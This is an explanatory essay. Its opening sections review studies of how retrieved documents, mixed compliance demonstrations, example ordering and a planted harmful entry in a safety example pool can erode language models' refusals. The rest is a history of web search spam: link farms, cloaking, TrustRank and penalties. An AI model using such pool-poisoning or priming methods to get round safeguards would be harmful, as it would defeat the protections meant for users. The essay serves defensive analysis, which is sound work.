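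A safety example pool retrieves on-topic text by design, so it could have the same side effect. Safety Context Retrieval lowered attack success rates, which suggests that this is not a serious problem when the entries are refusals, and that examples of an assistant refusing work better than a page of warnings.

Safety instructions alone are a weak remedy for a drop in refusals. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that access to Wikipedia lowered Gemma3-4B's refusal rate on one set of harmful tasks from 88% to 63%. Adding safety instructions raised it only to 79%.

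Retrieved text can also make classifiers less accurate. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), harmless documents changed five guard models' verdicts on harmful requests 10.9% of the time on average, and 72% of those changes turned a right verdict into a wrong one. Much of this effect appeared with a single document. Class-RAG's classifier may be less affected, because Meta trained it on prompts with retrieved examples, whereas the five models tested were general-purpose guards.

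### Mixing harmful and harmless examples

Unlike documents, which supply information, demonstrations show the model how an assistant behaves. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel tested the effect of demonstrations by filling the earlier turns of a conversation with 4 to 128 examples in which the assistant complied with every request, some harmful and the rest everyday. They then ended the conversation with one of 1,404 new harmful requests. With no examples, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 10.3% of these requests, OLMo-3.1-32B with 15.7%, Gemma-4-31B with 22.4% and Llama-3.1-8B with 33.8%.

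Llama, OLMo and Gemma generally complied more as the harmful share of the mix rose, while GPT-OSS's compliance stayed low throughout. The mix would not have mattered if the models had learned only that "the assistant complies".

To find out what the benign examples contributed, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful ones at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of benign ones, and fitted this model to the results:

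ln(odds of complying) = β₀ + β₁ ln(N_h + 1) + β₂ ln(N_b + 1)

N_h is the number of harmful examples and N_b the number of benign ones. A negative β₂ means that benign examples make harmful compliance less likely. Going from no benign examples to 31 multiplies the odds of complying by 32 to the power β₂, which gives the last column here:

| Model | β₂ | Change in odds from 31 benign examples |
|---|---|---|
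| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | −50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | −46% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | None detected |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | +12% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, first training stage only | +0.092 | +38% |

For Gemma and Llama, ordinary helpful examples unrelated to safety partly cancel the effect of harmful ones. Dai and Patel think the helpful examples remind the model of its usual "helpful and harmless" character. As the share of harmful examples varied, the same trends appeared when the benign examples answered requests that only sound dangerous. So the genuine, helpful answers of the coding assistant in the child-process example should not by themselves teach it to help with real attacks.

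The last row of the table shows a case where benign examples made a model less safe. OLMo's developers publish the model at several stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, more benign examples made OLMo more likely to comply with harmful requests. After the next stage, preference training with DPO, Dai and Patel could no longer detect this effect. The final stage, reinforcement learning, lowered compliance further without bringing the effect back.

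DPO therefore seems to have kept ordinary helpfulness from leading to harmful compliance. But the finished OLMo model still complied more as the share of harmful examples rose. The result also comes from a single model family, because few developers release these intermediate versions.

### The order of the examples

In those experiments, the harmful examples came last, right before the new request. Dai and Patel also tried other orders. With 64 examples, a quarter of them harmful, Gemma complied 51.1% of the time when the harmful ones came last and 22–32% of the time in the other orders. With no examples, it complied 22.4% of the time, so moving the harmful examples away from the end removed most or all of their effect.

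Llama reacted differently to the same mix, in which one-quarter of the examples were harmful. Its compliance rate fell from 33.8% with no examples to 19.7% when the harmful examples came first and 15.8% when the order was random. When half of the examples were harmful, putting them last instead of first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. Order had little effect on GPT-OSS.

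*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a possible mechanism, though it did not test safety. Some parts of the network attend more to later examples, and others mostly cancel this effect. Reordering twelve examples made no difference on average, but in half the prompts it changed the odds of an answer by more than a factor of 2.7.

In a layout like Han's, a planted entry that ranks first would get the influential last position. Shuffling the retrieved examples would be an easy precaution. But with four examples, the planted one would still come last a quarter of the time, and an attacker who can repeat the request would soon get that order.

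### Imitating examples or consulting them

How the prompt presents an example can matter more than the example's content. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight answers with reckless financial or sports advice, either as an assistant's earlier responses or as documents to consult. They then asked it questions from a general test, most of them on other subjects. The rate of misaligned replies stayed below 1% when the answers were presented as documents. When the same answers were presented as earlier responses, the rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports.

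GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no such difference, so not all newer models have this weakness. On Gemini, the difference for finance was largest with two to eight examples, about as many as a system retrieves from a safety pool. Longer lists of bad advice made the model refuse more often.

Liu and colleagues also tested the model with eight items retrieved from a collection that was half harmful and half safe. The prompt presented the items either as neutral evidence or as a pattern to continue. For finance, 26% of the retrieved items were harmful, and the model gave unsafe answers to related questions 1.0% of the time when the prompt presented the items as evidence and 18.8% when it presented them as a pattern. For sports, 46% of the retrieved items were harmful, and the corresponding rates were 2.6% and 54.5%.

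In a separate test, a system message telling the model to treat the text as untrusted evidence cut the rate of misaligned replies from 40–56% to zero. This approach suits a document collection, but it is a poor fit for a safety pool because developers want the model to imitate the examples it retrieves. A model that strictly followed the warning might also ignore the genuine refusals.

### One bad example among four

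The finance result is the closest available match to a pool in which one of four retrieved examples is bad. About a quarter of the items were harmful, they appeared alongside safe items on the same topic, and the model was meant to copy the items it was given. An unsafe answer nearly one time in five would be a serious failure for a safeguard. But the finance questions did not ask for help with a crime, and safety training makes models resist such requests much more strongly.

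Dai and Patel tested harmful requests with exactly one harmful example in four. With four examples in the prompt, the share of harmful examples made a statistically significant difference for every model except GPT-OSS. But their test compares all five shares from 0% to 100% at once, so it does not establish that one harmful example in four is enough to make a difference. Judging by the larger mixes, a single harmful example would probably make some models more compliant and have little effect on others. With Llama, it might not even cancel the restraining effect of the three safe examples.

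Real pools also differ from these experiments in two ways, the first of which should weaken a planted example and the second strengthen it. Dai and Patel's harmless examples were helpful answers to everyday requests, whereas the genuine neighbours of a dangerous request in a safety pool are mostly refusals, so three of them should counter a planted example more strongly than three everyday answers would. Dai and Patel also picked their examples at random, while a retriever picks the closest matches, which models copy more literally. None of these studies tested a closely matched harmful example alongside three refusals.

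One altered item in a small set can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on factual questions. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with one of three retrieved passages altered. The model no longer answered correctly 35.7% of the questions it had previously got right. It repeated the false detail in only 10.8% of runs, and often declined to answer instead. The test had only 37 different questions, and the prompt instructed the model to rely on the passages alone.

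A planted example of harmful compliance could make a model refuse more often, the opposite of what its author wanted. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, mixed harmful texts into the material retrieved for harmless questions. Across all their mixes, Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful texts grew. An attacker who wants false refusals might therefore be able to plant harmful texts instead of refusals, although a reviewer would spot the harmful texts more easily.

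None of these studies tested the child-process attack, and Class-RAG's reversed-label test left no correct examples to compete with the wrong ones.

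## Link farms and the manipulation of web search

In the experiments on documents and demonstrations, the bad text was already in the prompt when the test began. In practice it has to outrank other text to get there, and people have manipulated web search rankings for profit since the 1990s. On 12 March 2004, seven of a major search engine's top ten results for "kaiser pharmacy" were unrelated to the pharmacies of Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company. The first result led to sites selling "cheap" diet drugs. Two Stanford computer scientists, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2004), give this example in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, which aimed to catalogue all the important tricks then in use.

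They define spamming broadly, as any deliberate manipulation of rankings. Search engines usually combined a relevance score, which measured how well a page's text matched the query, with an importance score, which measured how popular the page was regardless of the query. Boosting techniques raise one or both scores. Hiding techniques conceal the boosting from users and the search company's reviewers without changing the scores.

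Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) collected three hand-checked samples from 2002 and 2003. Spam made up 6.9% and 8.1% of the pages in two of them and 18% of the sites in the third. The share could be much higher near the top of a ranking. In their survey *Adversarial Web Search*, Castillo and Davison (2011) cite a link-based ranking of 100 million pages in which 11 of the top 20 ranked there because of manipulation.

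### Term spam

Early search engines judged relevance by counting words. A typical score multiplied two numbers for each word in the query. The first, TF, is the word's share of all the words on the page. The second, IDF, is higher for words that appear on fewer pages. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and appears on 4 of the 40 pages in the collection:

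TF × IDF = (6/30) × (40/4) = 2

A spammer has little influence on IDF, which depends on everyone else's pages, but can set TF at will. Adding the word "apple" to the page 30 more times would raise TF to 36/60 and the score to 6.

Repetition like this targets a single query. In dumping, the spammer pastes in many unrelated words, sometimes a whole dictionary, so that the page matches many queries slightly. Dumping works best on rare words, because a page with a poor score can still rank near the top when only a couple of other pages match. A safety example pool is vulnerable in the same way on topics with few genuine entries. To get past filters that looked for plain repetition, spammers also scattered their keywords through copied news articles.

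*Link Analysis*, a chapter of the textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets*, describes a method that takes even less effort. A shirt seller who wants visitors, whatever they are searching for, searches for "movie", copies the text of the top result, and pastes it into the shirt page in the same colour as the background. The search engine then rates the shirt page as an excellent page about films.

Word matching could return poor results even when nobody cheated. Google's founders, Brin and Page, complained in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) that the standard method often returned very short pages containing the query and little else. One major search engine had responded to the query "Bill Clinton" with a page that contained only "Bill Clinton Sucks" and a picture. A safety pool's retriever has the same bias towards text that resembles the request.

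### Hidden text and cloaking

A page with "movie" on it thousands of times looks absurd to a visitor, so spammers hid the text by making it the same colour as the background. They also hid links by attaching them to transparent images one pixel wide.

Cloaking is a more thorough method. The server recognises a search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages, by its internet address or the name it sends with each request. It gives the crawler a page full of keywords, while ordinary visitors to the same web address get a different page. Redirection has a similar effect. The crawler indexes one page, but a script on that page immediately sends human visitors to another. Both tricks defeat a human check because the reviewer doesn't see the text used for ranking.

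Castillo and Davison describe a variant that worked until about 2005. The spammer set up a page that temporarily redirected the crawler to a reputable page. Search engines treated the two addresses as copies of one page and arbitrarily chose which one to show in the results. If they chose the spammer's, people looking for the reputable page landed on spam.

Some cloaking is harmless, such as sending the crawler a copy without advertisements and menus. To tell harmless cloaking from harmful cloaking, a search engine has to visit a page both as an identified crawler and disguised as an ordinary browser, and repeat the visits because many legitimate pages change between them. Castillo and Davison consider it infeasible to do this for every page on the web. They also point out that spam is not the same as poor quality. In 2006, for example, Google temporarily removed the German sites of BMW and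 Ricoh from its index.

### PageRank

Google's answer to term spam was to give less weight to what a page says about itself and more to what other pages say about it. Its founders treated links like citations in academic papers. Simply counting links would not have worked, because the shirt seller could create a million pages that all link to the shirt page. PageRank therefore gives a link more weight if it comes from a page that is itself important, and less if that page has many other links. In the form where all the scores add up to 1, the PageRank of page *i* is

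PR(i) = (1 − β)/n + β · Σ PR(j)/C(j)

where the sum covers every page *j* that links to *i*, C(j) is the number of links on page *j*, and *n* is the number of pages on the web. β is the damping factor, usually 0.85.

The formula describes an imaginary surfer who follows a random link from the current page with probability β and otherwise jumps to a random page on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there. *Link Analysis* first works through a four-page web without the jumps. A links to B, C and D; B links to A and D; C links only to A; and D links to B and C. The scores settle at 3/9 for A and 2/9 for each of the others. A gets half of B's score and all of C's, or 1/9 + 2/9 = 3/9.

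The model includes jumps because the real web has traps. Without jumps, if C linked only to itself, the surfer would never leave, and C would end up with all the PageRank. But jumps also give each page a small amount of PageRank, (1 − β)/n, even if nobody links to it, so a spammer can gain PageRank by creating pages.

### What a link farm gains

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina divide the web into three parts from the spammer's point of view. Most pages are inaccessible. Some are accessible, meaning that they belong to others but the spammer can add something to them, such as a comment. The rest are the spammer's own. A link farm consists of one target page, which the spammer wants people to find, and *m* supporting pages. Each supporting page links only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Links from accessible pages also lead to the target. *Link Analysis* calculates the target's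 PageRank, *y*, as follows:

1. The target passes on βy, split equally among the *m* supporting pages. Each of them also gets the income from random jumps, so each has a PageRank of βy/m + (1 − β)/n.
2. Each supporting page passes β times its PageRank back to the target. If *x* is the amount that arrives from outside the farm, then y = x + βm[βy/m + (1 − β)/n] = x + β²y + β(1 − β)·(m/n). The target's own income from jumps is small enough to ignore.
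3. Moving β²y to the left and dividing by 1 − β², which equals (1 − β)(1 + β), gives

y = x/(1 − β²) + (β/(1 + β)) · (m/n)

At β = 0.85, the first term is 3.6x and the second is 0.46·m/n. The factor of 3.6 arises because PageRank flows from the target to the supporting pages and back. Each round trip returns 72% of the previous amount, and 1 + 0.72 + 0.52 + … adds up to 3.6. The second term is the score the supporting pages receive from random jumps, reduced by damping.

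Suppose the web has *n* = 1 billion pages and PageRank is measured in multiples of the average page's score, 1/*n*. A spammer posts one comment on each of 200 blog pages, each with five times the average PageRank and 50 links. Each comment passes on 0.85 × 5/50 = 0.085, so the 200 comments give *x* = 17. Later the spammer gets a link from a newspaper page with 50,000 times the average PageRank and 100 links, which passes on 425.

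| What the spammer has | From outside links | From supporting pages | Target's PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments only | 17 | – | 17 |
| Comments and 10,000 supporting pages | 61 | 4,595 | 4,656 |
| The same and the newspaper link | 1,593 | 4,595 | 6,188 |

The farm raises the target's PageRank to about 270 times what the comments alone would give it. The newspaper link adds as much PageRank as 3,333 more supporting pages would, so a spammer who cannot build a bigger farm can look for better links instead. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) proves that outside links can always replace farm pages in this way. The comments contribute little PageRank here, but a crawler may need them to find the farm.

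A score of 4,656 times the average would have been very high on the real web. In August 2003 the search engine AltaVista had indexed about 31 million sites. Researchers sorted these by PageRank into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total PageRank. The top group held only 86 sites and the second held 665. Sites in the second group had, on average, about 2,300 times the PageRank of the average site in the index. Almost 20% of the sites sampled from that group were spam, as were almost half of those sampled from the ninth and tenth groups. The comparison with the example is loose, because AltaVista's figures are for whole sites and the samples had at most 50 sites per group, but some spam sites clearly reached scores in that range.

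*Link Spam Alliances* also proves that this layout gives the target the highest score possible for a farm of its size. Links between supporting pages only waste PageRank, as do links leading out of the farm. The target has to link to at least one supporting page, but not to all of them.

Two spammers can raise the PageRank of their target pages by cooperating. If each has 10,000 supporting pages, each target scores about 4,595 alone, ignoring outside links. If the two targets link to each other and drop their links to the supporting pages, both rise to about 8,500. The total PageRank of the two farms stays the same, but less of it sits on supporting pages that nobody is meant to visit. Sharing the supporting pages without linking the targets would give both targets the average of their old scores, which would not help the spammer with the bigger farm. Castillo and Davison call such deals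 collusion attacks, as opposed to Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many independent site owners. Spammers join a collusion attack only if they each gain from it.

Brin and Page had already noticed that a search engine could send the random jumps to a chosen page or group of pages instead of the whole web. They thought this could make it "nearly impossible" to mislead the system deliberately. A link farm outside that group would no longer receive rank from random jumps. TrustRank, a later defence, uses the same principle.

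### Link bombs

Google also used links to work out what a page was about. Most search engines credited the clickable words of a link, called anchor text, only to the page they appeared on. Google credited them to the page the link pointed to as well. Brin and Page explained that anchor text often describes a page better than the page's own text does, and that it lets a search engine find things that have no text, such as images. Anchor text was also harder to manipulate, because the shirt seller could write "movie" on the shirt page but could not easily get other people to write it in their links.

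In a link bomb, many people cooperate by linking to the same page with the same words, so that the page ranks highly for those words even if it does not contain them. Adam Mathes started an early one in 2001 by asking blog readers to link to a friend's site with the phrase "talentless hack". During the 2004 American presidential election, several search engines returned George W. Bush's home page as the first result for "miserable failure".

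Castillo and Davison note that link bombs typically target obscure queries. Few pages compete for "miserable failure", so bombers don't need many links to rank a page first. In 2004 the firm Dark Blue sponsored a contest to rank highest for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase invented for the contest, so there were no genuine pages to outrank. Most link bombs were jokes or political protests, and Google eventually changed its ranking system to deal with them.

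### J.C. Penney's links

A company that wants to rank first for "dresses" has far more competition and cannot count on volunteers, but it can pay for links. In the months before February 2011, the American department store J.C. Penney ranked first or nearly first on Google for a wide range of searches, including "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". It even outranked Samsonite for "Samsonite carry on luggage".

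The New York Times asked Doug Pierce, a search specialist at the firm Blue Fountain Media, to find out why. Pierce looked at which sites linked to Penney. David Segal reported in the newspaper's article *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search* (2011) that 2,015 pages with phrases such as "casual dresses", "evening dresses" or "little black dress" linked directly to Penney's dress page. Most of the sites had nothing to do with clothing. One was about nuclear engineering and another about casinos. The links raised the page's importance, as in a link farm, and their wording tied it to particular searches, as in a link bomb. But the pages belonged to many owners, and the newspaper concluded that someone had paid for the links. Penney denied authorising or knowing about the links, and dismissed its search consultants.

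The newspaper then sent its evidence to Google. Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against web spam, confirmed that the links broke the company's rules. Google had caught violations involving Penney's site three times before, most recently in November 2010. It had lowered the site's rankings each time but had not gone back to check whether the violations continued. This time its staff demoted the site by hand. Within about two hours, Penney fell from first place to 71st for "Samsonite carry on luggage".

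The penalty lasted 90 days. Search Engine Land's *90 Days Later, J.C. Penney Regains Its Google Rankings* reports that Penney then returned to the first or second page of results for some of the searches in the newspaper's article. A firm that tracked Penney's position on more than 2,000 phrases recorded over 900 major changes on 12 May. Search Engine Watch's *JCPenney's Google Penalty Up, So Are Profits* reports that competitors "moved aside" but otherwise kept their order.

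Search Engine Watch saw little short-term damage to the company, which had said that only 7% of its online traffic came from unpaid search results. The retailer Overstock.com, which Google also penalised in 2011, blamed the penalty for a 5% drop in sales. According to The Wall Street Journal, Overstock had offered discounts to students and staff at universities whose websites linked to its products. A three-month penalty may not deter a company that has already profited from months at the top of the search results, especially if the search engine doesn't find the links until a newspaper points them out.

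What strikes me as most useful to a defender is how Pierce found them.

A single link from a casino site to a page of dresses is weak evidence of manipulation, but 2,015 similar links from unrelated sites are hard to explain innocently.

### Pages, money and comment forms

A link farm requires control of many pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina wrote in 2005 that link farms had been too expensive to build a few years earlier, but had become very common because the price of domain names and web hosting had collapsed. Adding a page to an existing domain costs almost nothing, and each new domain costs a few dollars.

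Spammers also earned little per customer. Castillo and Davison cite estimates for 2005 of a few dollars per sale through Amazon or eBay, about $6 per sale of Viagra, and $20–40 per new member of a pornographic site. Few visitors bought anything, so a spammer needed millions of page views to make a profit and had to automate most of the work.

Spammers can also exploit links that other people made in good faith. When a domain expires, links to it remain on other sites for some time. A spammer who buys the domain inherits those links and can fill it with new pages. A slower method is to publish something useful, such as copies of software manuals, and add hidden links to the spam page. As people link to the manuals, some of the PageRank passes to the spam page.

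Spammers without money or many pages of their own influenced search rankings by posting links on blogs, guest books, message boards and wikis, where strangers could write on pages that search engines already rated as important. Moderators could not always stop them, because a spam comment can look ordinary. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's example, a reader praises the story and mentions a trip to a Las Vegas casino, with a link on the words "Las Vegas casino".

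## TrustRank and the other defences of search engines

PageRank doesn't distinguish a blogger's own link from one in a spammer's comment underneath, since both are on the same page. Brin and Page suggested sending the random jumps only to chosen pages, but somebody has to choose those pages, and nobody can check the whole web by hand. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) showed that fewer than 200 hand-checked sites could be enough to filter spam from a significant fraction of the web.

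TrustRank relies on approximate isolation, the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. People who run useful pages have little reason to send readers to spam. Spammers, however, often link to good pages, so a page's links to good pages are not evidence that the page itself is good. TrustRank therefore passes trust only forwards, from a good page to the pages it links to.

Trust also has to shrink as it passes from page to page. In a toy web of seven pages, the team tried giving full trust to every page within a fixed number of links of an approved one. This worked with a limit of two links, but with three, a spam page also received full trust. TrustRank therefore passes on only part of a page's trust and splits that part among the page's links, on the theory that people choose links more carefully when they make only a few.

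1. Rank all pages by how useful they would be as starting points, or seeds. Gyöngyi and colleagues reversed every link and computed PageRank on the result, which favours pages from which a surfer can reach many others.
2. Have an expert inspect the pages at the top of that list and mark each one as good or spam.
3. Make a list **d** with one number per page. The good seeds share a total of 1 equally, and every other page gets 0.
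4. Set the trust scores **t** equal to **d**, then recalculate them with the formula below until they settle. The team used 20 rounds.

t = βTt + (1 − β)d

T is a table of the links between pages. If page *j* links to page *i*, the entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1/C(j), where C(j) is the number of links on page *j*. Otherwise, the entry is 0. Multiplying T by t splits each page's trust equally among the pages it links to. β is the share of its trust that a page passes on, 0.85 as in PageRank. TrustRank differs from PageRank only in the last term, which PageRank spreads over all pages and TrustRank restricts to the good seeds.

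That change removes most of a link farm's score. In the earlier example, 4,595 of the target's 4,656 points came from random jumps to its 10,000 supporting pages. Under TrustRank those pages receive no jumps, so the second term of the farm formula disappears and leaves y = x/(1 − β²), where *x* is now the trust that arrives from outside. A farm that receives no outside trust scores zero, however many pages it has, but one that receives some can still multiply it by 3.6.

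### A four-page example

Gyöngyi and colleagues illustrate their notation with a web of four pages, in which page 1 links to page 2, page 2 to page 3, and page 3 to pages 2 and 4. Suppose that an expert has approved page 2, and that page 4 is spam whose owner left a link in a comment on page 3. The scores then have to satisfy

t₁ = 0
t₂ = 0.85(t₁ + t₃/2) + 0.15
t₃ = 0.85t₂
t₄ = 0.85t₃/2

Substituting the third line into the second gives t₂ = 0.36t₂ + 0.15, so t₂ = 0.235, and the other scores follow. In the last column of the table, the spammer has added a supporting page that exchanges links with page 4.

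| Page | PageRank | TrustRank | TrustRank with a supporting page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: good, but nobody links to it | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: approved seed | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| 3: good, with a spam comment | 0.151 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 4: spam | 0.102 | 0.085 | 0.306 |

TrustRank moves the spam page further below pages 2 and 3, but a single supporting page then lifts it above the approved seed. The example exaggerates the danger, because page 3 has only two links, so half the trust it passes on goes to the spammer. A link in a comment on a real page with 50 links would receive far less. Page 1 shows the opposite error, since a good page gets no trust until a trusted page links to it.

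### The test on AltaVista's index

The team tested TrustRank on the AltaVista index from August 2003, the same 31 million sites used to measure how much spam PageRank let through. Many of the sites that looked most useful as seeds were spam, because spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a hand-edited catalogue of the web, along with its links. The team took the top 25,000 candidates, dropped those that no major web directory listed, and inspected 1,250 of the remaining 7,900. Only 178 passed, each belonging to an identifiable organisation, such as a university, company or government body, which made the site less likely to degrade soon.

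The team measured the result on its sample of 1,000 sites from the 20 PageRank groups. Of these, 748 were usable, 613 good and 135 spam. The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam, whereas almost 20% of the second PageRank group was spam. Under TrustRank, spam sites from that group fell seven groups on average, while good sites mostly kept their positions.

TrustRank worked much less well further down the ranking. In the eleventh group, 31% of the usable sites were spam. Across the top ten groups, 86% of the sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, so most of the benefit was at the very top. The weaker results lower down matter less for a search engine, because few people look beyond the first results. The first author judged all the sites himself, after watching search-engine staff at work, which could have biased the results, as acknowledged in the paper.

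### Missing topics and new sites

More than a third of the sites in the index, 13.2 million, had no links from other sites. TrustRank gave all of them a score of zero, which did not separate good new sites from worthless ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues thought this did little harm, because such sites rank low under PageRank anyway. But a search engine that relied heavily on trust scores would be slow to raise good new sites in its rankings, especially on subjects that the seeds do not cover.

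Wu, Goel and Davison, in *Topical TrustRank*, traced a related bias to the number of seeds on each topic. Suppose there are *m* seeds on *n* topics, with mᵢ seeds on topic *i*, and let tᵢ be the trust scores that those seeds would produce on their own. TrustRank is then a weighted average:

t = (m₁t₁ + m₂t₂ + … + mₙtₙ)/m

In TrustRank, a topic with ten times as many seeds has ten times as much influence. If the seeds include many sports sites and few about image processing, a spammer who fools one sports site may outrank honest pages on image processing. Topical TrustRank instead adds up the topic scores with equal weight, t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ.

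Wu and colleagues show the effect in a web of eight pages, with one seed on the first topic and two on the second. Page 3 is one link from the first topic's seed, and page 6 is two links from the nearest seed. Page 3 is therefore more likely to be trustworthy, but TrustRank scores it 0.060 and page 6 0.085. Topical TrustRank reverses the order, with 0.173 for page 3 and 0.152 for page 6.

They tested the method on a general crawl of about 65 million pages and on a crawl of about 350,000 Swiss sites, for which a search company supplied a list of known spammers. The best version left up to 43.1% less spam among the top-ranked sites than TrustRank. Dividing the seeds at random instead of by topic gave erratic results, so the topics themselves seem to matter.

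Wu and colleagues expected equal weights to help because spammers prefer popular topics. An attacker who knew about the weights could aim at a small topic instead, where each seed now counts for more. A spammer can also buy a seed's domain after it expires and get the seed's full share of trust until somebody rechecks the list. Neither version prevents the leak in the four-page example, where a spammer gets a link onto a page that deserves its trust.

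### Classifiers, copies and clicks

A spam classifier can evaluate a new page before anyone has linked to it. To build one, editors label a sample of pages as spam or not spam, software measures features of each page, such as repeated words or the pattern of links around it, and a learning algorithm finds the combinations of features that distinguish spam from other pages.

The labels are hard to produce. Castillo and Davison point out that editors must first decide whether to label the page that contains a bad link, the page that benefits from it, or the link itself. Test results can also be misleading if pages from one domain appear in both the training set and the test set. Some features, such as a page's top-level domain, are informative but crude. In random samples that Castillo and Davison cite, 70% of .biz pages were spam, compared with 35% of .us pages and 20% of .com pages, so blocking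 every .biz page would also have removed the 30% that were honest.

Even people who study spam disagree about which sites count as spam. For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), two members of the team independently sorted frequently returned sites into categories such as magazine, review farm and spam, and agreed 76% of the time. Most of the disagreements they describe were about whether a site was a review farm (a site that mass-produces superficial product reviews) or something better or worse. A classifier trained on such labels will be unreliable on the same borderline sites.

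Near-duplicate detection targets spammers who copy text to save time. A common method cuts each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words, then divides the number of runs the two texts share by the number of distinct runs found in either. A 1,000-word page has 996 runs. If a copier changes one word in the middle, five runs change and the overlap is 991/1,001, or 99%. If the copier changes every fifth word, no run survives and the overlap is zero, although a reader would still recognise the text.

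Google's current spam policies cover this trick, listing automatic translation and synonym swapping as ways of disguising copied text. They also allow news sites to republish each other's articles, so a duplicate detector cannot separate legitimate copies from spam.

Clicks give search engines evidence about a page that comes from users rather than the page's author. If people keep returning from a result within seconds and trying the next one, the result is probably poor. But Castillo and Davison warn that spammers can pose as ordinary users and distort the rankings until somebody detects them. Rankings for rare queries are presumably the easiest to distort, as with link bombs. Google forbids automated queries, but it still has to identify who sends them. Social media sites can limit how fast an account posts, require tests that programs fail, and expel offenders, but a search engine has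 no such control over who publishes on the web.

Search companies disclose little about how they fight spam, as Bevendorff and colleagues complain, so outsiders can't tell how much each of these layers catches.

### Penalties and ranking updates

When automatic detection fails or the case is unclear, a Google employee can review a site and impose a manual action, as happened to J.C. Penney. The site then ranks lower or disappears from the results, and its owner can ask for reconsideration after fixing the problem. Manual review works for conspicuous cases but is far too slow for millions of sites.

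Google therefore also changes its ranking system. The Panda update of 2011 demoted sites with a lot of thin or copied text, and the Penguin update of 2012 demoted sites that relied on manipulative links and repeated keywords. Such updates apply to every site at once, including those no reviewer has seen, but they can also demote honest sites that share the same features.

Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced policies against three increasingly popular practices. Expired domain abuse, an old trick, means buying expired domains, for example to put casino pages at an elementary school's former address. Scaled content abuse means producing large numbers of nearly worthless pages, with or without AI. Site reputation abuse means publishing third-party pages on a trusted site to exploit its ranking. Google has since extended its definition of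 spam to include attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its search results.

Google's most recent spam update began in September 2026. It applied to all languages and took 13 days and 16 hours to roll out, compared with 19.5 hours for the March update, according to *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion* (Rijo, 2026). Judging whether an update worked requires comparing search results before and after it, because a longer rollout is not evidence of a more effective update.

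### How much spam still ranks

For about a year, ending in September 2023, Bevendorff and colleagues repeatedly ran 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" and collected the top 20 results for each. Many of the pages contained affiliate links, which earn the site's owner a commission on sales. The team used Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks a fixed collection of 200 million pages by simple word matching.

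| | Google, through Startpage | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Review farms among the most frequent sites | 16% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Spam among the most frequent sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |

Affiliate links are not spam in themselves, and the last two rows count sites, not search results. Product reviews attract more spam than most subjects, so these figures would be too high for search in general. ChatNoir's numbers are probably low because its collection is smaller and few people try to manipulate a research engine, where ranking highly makes no money, rather than because its ranking is better.

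Google's updates helped. After two updates in August and September 2022, several spam sites vanished from the results, and the pages with the most affiliate links contained fewer such links. Such pages then gradually regained ground until the next update. Some spam sites had started as plausible review sites and later switched to mass-produced product lists, so checking each site only when it was new would have missed them. Google's results were somewhat better at the end of the study than at the start, but text quality declined on all three commercial engines. These findings predate the 2024 policies and much of the growth in AI-written text.

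Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) covered a later period and a wider range of subjects in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*. They ran 1.4 million searches that people had shared on social media, once each in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About two-thirds of the pages returned for a typical search had changed by the next round, but the average quality score of the websites rose only from 0.782 to 0.792, despite three general ranking updates and two spam updates. The score rates how reliable a website is, so it would not reflect the removal of spam from sites with middling scores, but it gives no sign of a major improvement.

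The same study examined another defence, Google's banner warning users that search results might be unreliable. The banner appeared on 0.021% of searches in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third, although many of the searches that had triggered it still returned poor sites. Using a model trained on the banners, Robertson and colleagues found 29 to 58 times as many poor result pages as Google had marked. They call these cases data voids, which are searches for which good pages are scarce or unreliable ones dominate. Improving the ranking formula can't help much with searches that have no good pages.

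### Renting space on trusted sites

After search engines began to discount new domains and link farms, spammers could still pay a site that already ranked well to publish their pages. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a dubious payday-loan company that pays a respected website to do this. SEO stands for search engine optimisation, the practice of getting pages to rank higher.

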